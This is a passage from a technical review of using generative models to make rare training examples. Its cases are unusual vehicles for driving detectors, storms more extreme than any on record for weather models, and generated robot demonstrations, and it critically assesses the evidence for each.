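Their generator takes a 3D box, a category, a reference picture and a line of text for each object in the scene. The box sets the truck's position, and the picture and text set its appearance. Because the generator's training data contained very few such trucks, the researchers fine-tuned it on an equal mix of rare and ordinary clips. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small add-on matrices for a few hundred steps, which limits how much the generator can forget.

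They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks in varied scenes and added them to the detector's training data:

| Detector's training data | Tree-hauling trucks found | Ordinary objects (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7 |
| 50,000 real clips + 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8 |

This is a large improvement, and it didn't reduce performance on ordinary objects. The outside information came from the few real clips and from what the generator had learned about trees, trucks and roads.

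The results don't include a detector trained on the real rare clips, repeated often enough to affect training. A detector that finds 1% of these trucks might improve a lot after training on a few real ones, in which case the generator's contribution would be smaller than it looks. We also don't know how much of the gap to an oracle the generator closes, because there are too few real trucks to train one.

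The test set contains 99 labelled boxes, so the detector went from finding one to finding 69. But at ten frames a second, a single truck in view for ten seconds could supply all 99 boxes. Because so few trucks were recorded, the test set may also include some that the generator was trained on. A stricter test would use trucks filmed later or by another company.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a version that needs no rare clips. They edited the first frame of a video to replace a bus with a tree-hauling truck or a cement mixer, and the generator continued the scene. They show example images but no detector results.

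### Keeping what a generator already knows

General image generators are trained on many images of snow, but they may lose the ability to generate it when researchers fine-tune them on driving data recorded without it. *FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and steering it with ControlNet, the add-on that Lim and colleagues used for the Korean digital twins.

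The difficulty is keeping the six camera views consistent without adding new layers. Stable Diffusion already has *self-attention* layers, in which each patch of an image gathers information from the other patches. The same weights work for any number of patches, so Jeong and colleagues feed in the patches from all six views together. They also let each frame use information from the previous one. When they added trainable layers to do the same job, the views were still consistent, but a prompt for heavy snow produced only weak signs of snow.

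Jeong and colleagues used CLIP scores to measure how well images matched descriptions of snowy driving. Ordinary driving images scored 0.195 and real snowy ones scored 0.271. FrozenDrive's images scored 0.251, about 73% of the way from the ordinary score to the snowy one, while two generators with more extensive training on driving data got 43% and 30% of the way. These scores mostly reflect an image's overall style, and the researchers didn't test a detector in snow.

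They did test one at night and in rain. They first trained a driving model called SparseDrive on normal scenes, then continued training with some of those scenes converted to the target condition, keeping the original labels. The table shows detection scores on 12 real scenes for each condition:

| Source of the converted scenes | Night (mAP) | Rain (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 31.6 |
| Hand-written image filters | 7.4 | 30.8 |
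| DriveArena | 8.9 | 33.5 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 33.9 |
| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 35.2 |

The model trained with FrozenDrive's images also planned better at night, with its average distance from the human driver's path falling from 1.40 to 0.93 metres. The model in the first row had less training than the others, so the filters are a fairer comparison, and FrozenDrive beat them by almost 11 points at night.

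But these gains don't show that the frozen knowledge helped, because the generator's driving data, nuScenes, includes thousands of night and rain images. The paper calls both conditions "seen". Only SparseDrive was trained without them. Training it on the real night images would have provided an oracle to compare against, and would have shown whether a team that has such images needs the generator.

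Jeong and colleagues also gave rare objects more weight when training ControlNet. A pixel p on an object of class k counts

1 + 0.02 · (all labelled objects / objects of class k)

times as much as the background. For cars, which make up 44% of the objects, the factor is about 1.05, and for bicycles, at 1%, it is about 3. They then ran a detector on the generated images to see whether it could recognise what they were supposed to contain. Its average precision rose from 1.9 to 9.2 for bicycles and from 0.4 to 10.0 for motorcycles. On real images the detector scored 36 and 39, so most of the generated ones were still poor.

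### How many unusual scenes to add

If a few synthetic scenes help, adding more seems like the obvious next step. Zeng and colleagues, who insert 3D objects into recorded scenes, tested this by increasing the number of altered scenes from 7 to 14 and 35. Seven scenes with ten kinds of object gave them 420 training samples, alongside 28,130 real ones. They trained the detector for the usual number of passes through the data, then for two and three times as many:

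| Training data (mAP) | Usual training | Twice as long | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 36.1 | 42.2 | 43.1 |
| + objects pasted in without a generator | 40.1 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| + 7 generated scenes | 40.7 | 43.6 | 44.5 |
| + 14 generated scenes | 40.4 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| + 35 generated scenes | 39.7 | 42.3 | 43.6 |
| + 7 generated scenes, plus restyled copies | 41.2 | 44.2 | 44.8 |

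Using seven scenes gave the best scores at every training length, and with twice the usual training, using 35 was barely better than using none. The differences are small but probably not due to chance, because repeating the experiment with other sets of seven scenes changed the scores by at most 0.2 points.

Varying the synthetic scenes helped more than adding new ones. Restyling the seven scenes as rain or night raised the score by 0.3 to 0.6 points, while going from 7 to 14 scenes lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5, although both doubled the number of synthetic samples. The generator's contribution depended on the length of training. With the usual training, simply pasting objects into the pictures gave most of the benefit. With three times as much training, pasting gave no benefit, but the generated scenes still added 1.4 points.

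Zeng and colleagues suggest that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. However, they tested on ordinary nuScenes recordings, where that dilution would do the most harm. The 35 scenes might still have been the best choice for a detector that has to recognise objects in unexpected places, but finding out would require a test set of such cases.

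## Storms more severe than any in the training record

Engineers often design flood defences for a 100-year storm, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. A ten-year rainfall record has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Researchers use the term *gray swan* for an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the record. Generated storms could help people plan for such events and train models to forecast them, but only if the generator can produce storms more severe than any in its training data. The most direct way to test this is to remove the worst storms from the training data and see whether a model can still handle them.

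### A forecaster trained without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran this test on the weather model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). FourCastNet takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the process for longer forecasts. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

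Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. The researchers removed every training sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly means every sample with a Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone. This removed a quarter of the data, so they made a control set by removing a random quarter that contained no such cyclones. Two other sets each left out the strong cyclones of only one ocean. The researchers trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

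| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Cyclones in that ocean strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

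When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. These networks did about as well on global weather and weak cyclones as the networks trained with strong cyclones, so the failure did not show up in the usual scores.

The networks' training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. Training on low pressures in the first kind of storm didn't help the networks with the second. Networks did better when their training data included strong tropical cyclones from another ocean, though usually not as well as networks trained on everything.

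The same pattern may explain a successful forecast of record rain in Dubai. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell around the city in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm, yet GraphCast, another learned forecaster, predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute the forecast's success to similar storms in the training data from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which those storms never brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours, leaving the Dubai data unchanged. The forecast for Dubai then dropped to just over 30 mm, while the predicted winds and pressures stayed accurate.

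This shows that rainfall in other regions affects the Dubai forecast. But GraphCast uses the same weights everywhere, so training on the altered data may have given it a false upper limit on rain from this kind of storm. That limit would have worsened the Dubai forecast however GraphCast had originally learned to make it.

AI weather models have improved since FourCastNet. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's FGN with the main European physics-based ensemble. FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of position for about 90% of the 41 cyclones scored from 2025, but it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is on average at least a day ahead of leading operational models on track, intensity and size.

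The evidence is mixed for other kinds of record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* favours physics-based models, while *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds the opposite for record heat. None of these comparisons removed strong events from the training data, so they don't overturn the FourCastNet result.

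### A rainfall generator tested on withheld storms

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, ran a similar test on StormGen, a diffusion model that generates hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas. It was trained on 268 of the 389 storms in a ten-year archive.

StormGen normally receives the first six hours of rainfall from a real storm, plus a description of the storm it should produce. The description can include duration, peak rainfall rate, total rainfall and the share of the region that gets wet. A user can leave some of these out, because the generator also receives a marker showing which ones are present. It then generates all the remaining hours together, which avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts one hour at a time from its own earlier predictions.

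For the main test, Tsao and colleagues withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. After training StormGen on the remaining data, they gave it the opening rainfall of each withheld storm, but not the storm's duration or peak, and asked for a storm of an extreme type that they had defined from the same remaining data.

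StormGen generated 32 versions of each storm. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. For example, a match for a 40-hour storm that peaked at 100 mm an hour would have to last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 80 to 125 mm an hour. The share of matches varied from storm to storm but didn't fall steadily as severity increased.

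This is better than the FourCastNet result would suggest, but the two tests differ in difficulty. FourCastNet had to predict tropical pressures that were absent from its training data. StormGen's boundary applied to duration and peak rainfall jointly, so some withheld storms may have combined a duration and a peak that each appeared in training. The paper doesn't give the boundary's position, so we can't tell how many withheld storms required new values. The request also told StormGen to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that a storm will be extreme.

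The 34.4% figure also lacks a comparison. Training a version of StormGen on all the storms would show how much withholding some of them mattered, and pairing extreme storms at random with the withheld ones would show how many matches to expect by chance.

For Harvey, the researchers gave the model only one hour of rainfall, from near the time of landfall, and generated 64 continuations. They compared the rainfall over the next 24 hours in two river catchments north of central Houston with an estimate from a weather model that uses radar and other observations. That estimate was 168 mm, which was within the range of the continuations. The median continuation had 268 mm, about 60% more than the estimate, and a tenth of the continuations had more than about 460 mm.

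The abstract's claim that StormGen successfully reconstructed Harvey's extreme catchment totals overstates the result. StormGen did produce long storms with repeated bursts of heavy rain, like Harvey, even though it was not trained on Harvey.

### The wet bias

Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen's storms tend to be longer and wetter than real ones. In the Harvey test, part of the excess may come from the request for an extreme storm.

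Another possible cause is the choice of training data. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) examines short-range rainfall generators whose developers select wetter periods for training because most hours are dry. A generator learns the rainfall probabilities in its training set, so it learns to produce too much rain. If the developers select the test data the same way, a generator with this error can score better than one without it. Nobody has shown that this explains StormGen's bias.

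A wet bias matters a great deal if engineers want to know how often a particular storm will come, but less if they only want to know what a flood barrier would do in it. Tsao and colleagues therefore say that the frequency and size of the generated storms need calibration before anyone uses the storms to estimate the chance of extreme rainfall.

### Scenarios and years of record

Even without a wet bias, generated storms wouldn't add years of observations to the record. Suppose a region had two severe storms in ten years. If they occur independently, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one in 40 years to seven in ten years (a 95% confidence interval). As with the million values drawn from 25 measurements, generating 1,000 variants of the two storms wouldn't narrow that range.

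The mix of storms in a generated catalogue also depends on what its makers request. If half their requests are for severe storms, half the catalogue will be severe. Continuations that start from the same opening aren't independent, so 64 continuations of Hurricane Harvey can't be counted as 64 separate storms.

The paper applies the same rule to an older method, *stochastic storm transposition*, which moves recorded storms to new places in the same region. A program called RainyDay used 18 years of Texas rainfall data to run 100 simulations of 1,000 years each. Tsao and colleagues point out that the simulations are still based on 18 years of observed climate.

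Generated storms can still be useful as scenarios, because the same amount of rain can cause very different floods. The researchers scaled 39 historical rainfall patterns to the same total of 429 mm in 24 hours, so they differed only in where and when the rain fell. The middle 80% of the simulated peak river flows ranged from 4,090 to 10,135 cubic metres per second. A standard design storm, with rain spread evenly over the catchment, produced a peak of 4,642.

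A good catalogue should therefore contain many kinds of severe storm. Tsao and colleagues took the most severe 2% of a set of reference storms and counted how many had a close counterpart in each catalogue. StormGen's catalogue contained a close counterpart for 45% of them, compared with 33% for an equally large catalogue of real storms and 3% for the catalogue made by transposition. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, so StormGen did about as well as real storms. This comparison is separate from the test with withheld extremes.

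The paper also reports what share of real flood responses a catalogue covers, but those results don't measure StormGen's contribution. According to the detailed section, the scenarios added to the catalogue were altered versions of historical rainfall, standing in for StormGen's output in a proposed experiment. That section reports that coverage rose from 72.4% to 96.6%, while the introduction reports a rise from 60% to 76% when scenarios were added to 12 historical storms. According to the supplement, a comparison with NowcastNet, a short-range forecaster, also uses constructed examples.

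### Searching for a worse storm

StormGen has to learn from rainfall data how storms develop. Another approach starts with a model that already contains atmospheric physics and looks for starting conditions that lead to an extreme storm. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale atmosphere and adds learned corrections for what the equations leave out. The model is *differentiable*, so a computer can calculate how a small change anywhere in the starting conditions would affect the forecast.

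Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal looked for a small change that would send it to the US East Coast instead, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They used gradient descent to minimise

J = (h − g)² + α · (mean squared change to the starting conditions) + β · (mean squared change during the first hour)

Here h measures the predicted pressure near where Sandy came ashore, and g is a very low target value. The second term keeps the starting conditions close to the real ones, and the third prevents the search from exploiting short-lived noise. The search repeats the forecast 1,000 times, adjusting the starting conditions after each one.

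In the unaltered forecast, Fiona went to Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. In the forecast produced by the search, it turned sharply west, merged with a low-pressure system from farther north and reached 919 hPa, compared with about 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather. The result depends on how much change the researchers allow. With α five times as large, the storm reached only 940 hPa, and with no limit on the changes it reached 896 hPa.

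The search doesn't show how likely such a storm is. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of a similar size came close to it. The system that merged with the hurricane was about as cold as any on record in that area at that time of year, so the storm may be near the limit of what is plausible. NeuralGCM's grid cells were about 300 km wide in this experiment, too wide to represent a hurricane's core. It put Fiona's pressure at 985–990 hPa for most of the forecast, but the actual pressure was 930–935 hPa. Versions with finer grids, given the same altered starting conditions, still produced a storm stronger than Sandy.

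The physics in the model may matter here. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that fully learned weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny disturbances seen in physics-based ones. A search through a fully learned model could therefore find paths to extreme storms that the real atmosphere couldn't take. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) still uses a learned generator, which creates 1,000 weather sequences, each 66 hours long, that all end in the same extreme event, such as Hurricane Sandy. According to the paper, the sequences are not all necessarily realistic.

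### Sampling rare events with their probabilities

*Rare-event sampling* can produce extreme events and also estimate how often they occur. Suppose a simulation has to pass three stages to reach a heat wave, each with a probability of 1 in 10, so the heat wave has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Of 400 ordinary simulations, we would expect 0.4 to produce the heat wave.

Now suppose we stop all 400 simulations after the first stage and keep the 40 or so that passed. We make ten slightly different copies of each, which makes 400 again, and give each copy a tenth of the original's weight. We do the same after the second stage, and about 40 simulations then pass the third. Each has a weight of 1/100, so the estimated probability is (40/400) · (1/100) = 1 in 1,000. This gives us 40 examples and the right probability, using about as much computation as 400 simulations.

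Deciding which simulations to copy is difficult. Copying those that are already hot works for a hot season but not for a week-long heat wave, because today's temperature is a poor guide to the temperature in two weeks. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) uses an emulator trained on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. At intervals, the emulator forecasts how each PlaSim simulation will develop. The method copies the simulations likely to produce extreme heat, drops others and adjusts the simulations' statistical weights. PlaSim then continues the simulations, so the extreme events come from the physics-based model.

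PlaSim takes little enough compute that the researchers could check their results against 50,000 ordinary simulations. With only 400 simulations, the method accurately estimated the frequency of heat waves in France and the US Midwest as rare as once in 50,000 years. Ordinary sampling with the same number of simulations was accurate only for heat waves as rare as about once in 50 years.

On its own, the emulator got the frequencies wrong even for events that happen every few decades. But it could still identify which simulations were heading for a heat wave, which is all the method requires. This suggests a useful approach to other rare events, in which a learned model selects the cases to simulate and a trusted simulator produces the examples. The resulting probabilities are still those of PlaSim's simulated climate, and Lancelin and colleagues didn't test how well they match the real one.

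Running the whole procedure inside an emulator would take less compute, but the emulator's gaps would then limit what the procedure can find. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) did this for hurricanes. Its emulator underrepresents hurricanes of Category 3 and above, so the researchers set their target intensity below Category 3.

### Learning about a warmer climate from simulations

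Climate change adds another difficulty, because historical data contain no examples of a much warmer world. Climate simulations do, but they often get heavy rain wrong. In *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) trained a diffusion model on a coarse climate model's simulations of the past and future, then briefly fine-tuned it on historical data. The diffusion model generates a map of the weather for a given global temperature and day of the year.

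Nobody can check such maps against the real weather of 2100, so the researchers used a second, more detailed climate model in place of real observations. They fine-tuned the generator on that model's simulation of 1950–2015 and tested it on the model's simulation of 2080–2100. By then the simulated world was more than 3°C warmer, and the wettest day of the year brought about 30% more rain.

The fine-tuned generator closely matched the distribution of daily rainfall over land in the warmer period, including the extremes. In the tropics, rainfall on the wettest day rose by 7.7% per degree of warming in the generator's output, compared with 6.6% in the detailed model and 3% in the coarse one. The generator closed 131% of the gap by the usual formula, which means it overshot the detailed model's increase.

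To preserve what the generator had learned about warming, fine-tuning used only 2,500 steps, compared with about 100,000 in the original training, and made smaller changes at each step. The regional pattern of change still came largely from the coarse model, so a mistake in that pattern would probably remain after fine-tuning. The generator also sometimes produced implausibly heavy rain, which Bouabid and colleagues link to poor score estimates where training data are sparse.

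They then fine-tuned the generator on ERA5 instead. The result suggests that rainfall extremes that used to occur once in 50 years would be about four times as frequent over land with 3°C of warming. This estimate is higher than those of most climate models, and the researchers caution that the generator may be too sensitive to warming.

### Training a forecaster on the results

None of these studies used the extremes it produced to train a forecaster. Hakim and Agrawal mention synthetic training data as a possible use, and Lancelin and colleagues propose training emulators on their catalogues of rare events. In the FourCastNet paper, Sun and colleagues suggest adding extreme storms from physics-based simulations to the training data. They are more doubtful about generative models, which at the time hadn't been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

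In *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data*, Yakout, Maiti and colleagues (2026) built a generator to supply more examples of rare cyclones, which made up 202 of their 140,514 samples. They measured how closely the spatial detail of the generated samples matched that of real ones, which doesn't show whether a detector would learn from them. The survey *Beyond the Norm* (2025) reports that floods generated by a GAN improved forecasts of river flow during extreme rain, but doesn't state whether the test floods were larger than those on record.

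*A deep convolutional neural network model for rapid prediction* (2020) trained a flood model on artificial river-flow curves and tested it on the floods of 2005 and 2015 in Carlisle, England. The researchers constructed those curves without a learned generator. In *Physics-informed reservoir characterization from bulk and extreme pressure events* (2026), which studied pressure in underground reservoirs rather than floods, adding generated rare events to the training data reduced errors on extremes.

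No one therefore appears to have trained a forecaster on generated storms and tested it on real storms more severe than any real storm it was trained on. The FourCastNet experiment provides most of what such a test would need. The networks trained without strong cyclones could serve as the baseline, those trained on everything as the oracle, and the 20 real Category 5 cyclones as the test set. Researchers would add generated cyclones to the reduced training set, train new networks and calculate how much of the gap between baseline and oracle they close. If the generator had also been trained without strong cyclones, the result would show whether its cyclones could make up for the missing ones.

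StormGen couldn't generate training examples for FourCastNet as it stands, because it produces only rainfall and FourCastNet needs 20 atmospheric variables across the globe. A generated cyclone would also have to fit the weather around it, which Sun and colleagues expect to be difficult even for cyclones from a physics-based model. The amount of computing would be manageable, since one network takes about a week to train on four GPUs and five would take roughly 140 GPU-days.

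## Robot demonstrations made by video models

Robot researchers have trained policies on generated examples and then tested them on real robots, in tasks or places that were absent from the robots' own recordings. This full test has not yet been done for storms.

A policy usually learns from *demonstrations*. A person steers the robot by remote control while it records its camera images and its *actions*, the commands that move its joints. Each new task or place requires more demonstrations. A video model can generate video of a robot doing almost anything, but the video contains no actions, so *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to infer them.

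### From a photograph to a demonstration

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned WAN2.1, a large ready-made video model, on recordings of 2,884 demonstrations in which a GR1 humanoid robot picked things up and put them down in one laboratory. This taught the model how the robot looks and moves. To preserve what the model had learned from internet video, they trained only small add-on matrices, as Cheng and colleagues did for tree-hauling trucks. In a separate test with new behaviours, an automatic judge rated WAN2.1 as following none of the instructions before fine-tuning and 72% of them afterwards.

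They then gave the model a photograph of a starting scene and an instruction, such as to water some flowers, and the model generated a video of the robot doing the task. Someone had to go to each new place to take the photograph.

An *inverse dynamics model* filled in the actions. It receives two frames, o, and estimates the actions, a, that took the robot from the first to the second:

â(t), …, â(t+H) = h(oₜ, oₜ₊ₕ)

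where H is the number of steps between the frames. This is easier than a policy's job because the model doesn't have to decide what to do, only work out what the robot did. It learned from the same pick-and-place recordings. Since it never sees the instruction, it can in principle label a pouring motion too, provided that the arm moves in ways it has seen before.

Finally, they trained a policy on the videos and the inferred actions. A policy normally also receives the robot's joint positions, which the videos don't contain, so they set these to zero.

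The outside information came from internet video, which shows what pouring looks like, and from the photographs of the new places. For the video model, a humanoid pouring water is a new combination of familiar parts. This is easier to generate than unfamiliar speeds and sizes, which small generators got wrong in controlled tests.

### New behaviours and new places

The researchers generated 50 demonstrations for each new behaviour in the laboratory. They compared the resulting policies with one trained on the real pick-and-place demonstrations. All of these policies started from GR00T N1, a general-purpose robot model.

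| Test on the real robot | Tasks | Trials per task | Real pick-and-place demonstrations | Generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviours in the laboratory | 14 | 10 | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| Familiar and new behaviours in new places | 13 | 10 | 0% | 28.5% |

Jang and colleagues call these scores success rates, but they include partial credit. Picking up a bottle without pouring earned half a point, as did moving the hand toward a keyboard without pressing a key. The scoring rules and the score for each task imply that the policies trained on generated data completed between 25 and 55 of the 140 attempts at new behaviours, or 18% to 39%. The improvement is still large. For watering flowers, the score of 95% means nine complete successes in ten attempts, while the comparison policy's 50% could come entirely from picking up the bottle.

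We can't compute the share of the gap closed for these tasks, because nobody recorded real demonstrations of them. But the paper has the necessary scores for nine other tasks that do have real demonstrations. The baseline used 10 to 25 demonstrations per task, and the oracle used all 40 to 100.

| Robot | Few real demonstrations | Few real + generated | All real demonstrations | Share of the gap closed |
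|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid (4 tasks) | 37.2% | 46.5% | 69.2% | 29% |
| Franka arm (3 tasks) | 23.3% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 40% |
| SO-100 arm (2 tasks) | 21.0% | 45.5% | 38.0% | 144% |

The 144% figure depends on a single tic-tac-toe task, on which three policies scored 25%, 65% and 40% over ten trials each. On the other SO-100 task, picking up strawberries, the share was 47%.

Generated demonstrations also helped much less than ordinary ones in RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks. Adding 240,000 generated demonstrations to 2,400 ordinary ones raised the average success rate from 32.1% to 39.9%. Adding 4,800 ordinary demonstrations instead raised it to 49.6%. Generating the 240,000 took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-minutes per demonstration.

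### Plausible videos with wrong actions

A generated demonstration can go wrong in two ways. The video may show something impossible, such as a cup that sticks to the side of a hand, in which case the actions inferred from it wouldn't work. Or the video may be fine, but the inverse dynamics model may infer the wrong actions from it. If the model underestimates every movement by 2%, a 50 cm reach stops 1 cm short, which could be enough to miss a handle. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), which turns videos of people into videos of robots, found an inverse dynamics model less accurate about wrist positions than a direct reconstruction of the human hand, and corrects the wrist accordingly.

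The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that DreamGen doesn't validate individual demonstrations. But Jang and colleagues did replay some inferred actions in a simulator, and concluded that most of the problems came from the videos. In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of replay into an automatic filter.

The program runs the inferred actions on a simulated copy of the robot and films the result. If the actions are right, the simulated robot should move like the one in the generated video. A small network compares the two clips and estimates the probability that the motions match. The program discards the demonstration if that probability is 50% or less.

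To train the network, the researchers replayed real demonstrations in the simulator. Each real clip and its replay formed a matching pair. For mismatches, they paired the clip with a different moment of the replay, or with the replay of another demonstration of the same kind of skill. The network therefore had to detect differences in the movement itself. The researchers didn't have to label any pairs by hand.

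The filter was tested on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 trials each. Every policy trained first on a general set of demonstrations and then on 300 demonstrations of each task. In every row of the table except the first, the general set included generated demonstrations, which numbered 10,000 before filtering.

| Generated demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| DreamGen's method | 19.5% |
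| More varied objects, backgrounds and lighting | 22.7% |
| + removal of videos that a vision-language model finds implausible | 24.2% |
| + replay, comparing the clips with an off-the-shelf video encoder | 26.0% |
| + replay, comparing the clips with the trained network instead | 29.3% |

Checking only the videos added 1.5 points to the score, which could be chance with 1,200 trials per policy. The trained network added another 5.1 points, which is less likely to be chance. Two other filters that check only the video left the score at about 23%.

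The complete filter helped less when the policy also had 1,000 demonstrations of each task instead of 300, raising the score only from 34.0% to 34.6%. A policy trained on 300 demonstrations per task plus filtered generated data still did slightly better than one trained on 1,000 and no generated data, which scored 27.9%.

Kim and colleagues also inspected 400 generated demonstrations by hand and found 27 (about 7%) with an accurate video but wrong actions, which fits the earlier finding that bad videos are the more common problem. Their filter discarded 19 of the 27, while a filter that judges only the video discarded one. The 19 discards alone are weak evidence for the filter, because discarding 70% of all demonstrations at random would remove about as many. The comparison with the off-the-shelf encoder is better evidence, because both versions kept the same number of demonstrations.

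On real robots, the researchers used the network to choose the best of four generated versions of each demonstration. They had real demonstrations only for the familiar tasks.

| Task | Trials | Real data only | + generated, unselected | + generated, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLEX humanoid: move a can (familiar) | 24 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 47.9% |
| ALLEX humanoid: move a cup (new object) | 24 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
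| ALLEX humanoid: pour from a can (new behaviour) | 24 | 0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| OpenArm humanoid: lift a box (new object) | 32 | 6.3% | 9.4% | 15.6% |

Selection helped in every row, but each difference is small for so few trials. Lifting the box succeeded five times with selection and three times without it. There is again no oracle for the new objects and behaviours.

The simulator is a second source of outside information because it supplies the robot's geometry and mechanics, but it checks only whether the robot's motion matches the video. If a generated cup floats into the hand while the arm moves normally, the replay may match perfectly, and the vision-language model has to detect the error.

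Other projects also use this kind of check. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar motion filter for the training data of a general-purpose robot model. *EVO-WAM* (2026) starts with a model that generates both a video and actions, and uses an inverse dynamics model to test whether they agree. *VeriTouch* (2026) screens generated touch readings as well as video. It also describes a method called EVA, which rewards a video generator when the inferred actions are smooth and within the robot's speed limits.

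### Checking that the task succeeds

A stronger check also simulates the objects. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the robot's workspace and the relevant objects in 3D from a few photographs, replays each generated demonstration there, and keeps it only if the simulated robot completes the task. This catches cases in which the gripper appears in the flat image to hold an object but is actually in front of or behind it.

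This method uses no human demonstrations. A program collects 100 to 150 simulated demonstrations per task, and the researchers use them to fine-tune the video model and the inverse dynamics model. An image editor then makes new starting photographs with different backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting. The table gives averages over seven real tasks, with 20 trials each, for two kinds of policy.

| Training data (50 demonstrations per task) | Diffusion Policy, familiar setting | Diffusion Policy, changed setting | π0.5, familiar setting | π0.5, changed setting |
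|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 54% | 4% | 64% | 16% |
| Generated and checked | 43% | 36% | 55% | 49% |

Training on real demonstrations worked better than training on generated ones in the familiar setting, but much worse once the surroundings changed. However, the researchers had asked the image editor for the same kinds of change that they later tested. Editing the backgrounds in the real videos, which leaves the recorded actions valid, might have removed much of the difference without a video model. The paper doesn't test this.

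In the familiar setting, replacing half of the demonstrations that passed the check with ones that failed it cut the scores from 43% to 21% for Diffusion Policy and from 55% to 24% for π0.5. Some of that drop may come from having fewer good demonstrations rather than from the bad ones. Training a policy on the good half alone would have shown how much.

### Starting from known actions

Another way to avoid wrong actions is to start with the actions and generate only the pictures. *Building Scalable Real-World Robot Data Generation via Compositional Simulation* (Qin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with paired simulation, which Lim and colleagues used for Korean streets. The generator learned from 200 pairs of real and simulated demonstrations of ten tasks, then translated new simulated demonstrations into realistic video. The simulator supplied the actions, so they didn't have to be inferred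 from the video.

The translation still has to preserve the motion. If the generated gripper closes too late, the recorded action no longer matches the video. The generator therefore receives the actions as well as the simulated video. When it received only the video, it sometimes got the gripper's timing wrong.

In the real demonstrations, every object started within a small area of the tabletop. The simulated demonstrations also included starting positions outside that area. The results table combines six of the paper's eight test settings, including shaking a bottle, stacking blocks and moving a playing card, with 30 trials each.

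| Demonstrations per task | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real | 26% | 0% |
| 20 real | 59% | 4% |
| 10 real + 200 simulated, untranslated | 18% | 3% |
| 10 real + 200 simulated, translated | 77% | 43% |
| 200 simulated, translated, no real | 42% | 22% |

The untranslated demonstrations also covered the new positions, but they barely helped. Longer training can't be the main explanation either, since both mixtures had 210 demonstrations and training made the same number of passes through each.

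With 10 real demonstrations as the baseline and 20 as the oracle, the translated data closed 153% of the gap at familiar positions. This figure overstates the method's benefit because the generator's 200 training pairs, at 20 recordings per task, appear to include all of the real demonstrations, so the policy labelled "10 real" had indirect access to the other ten. The policy trained on 20 real demonstrations is the fairer baseline, and the translated data improved on it by 18 points.

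For new positions there is no oracle, because all 20 real demonstrations started in the familiar area. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that 20 real demonstrations at the new positions would have worked as well there as the existing ones did at familiar positions. The translated data then closed

(43 − 4) / (59 − 4) = 71%

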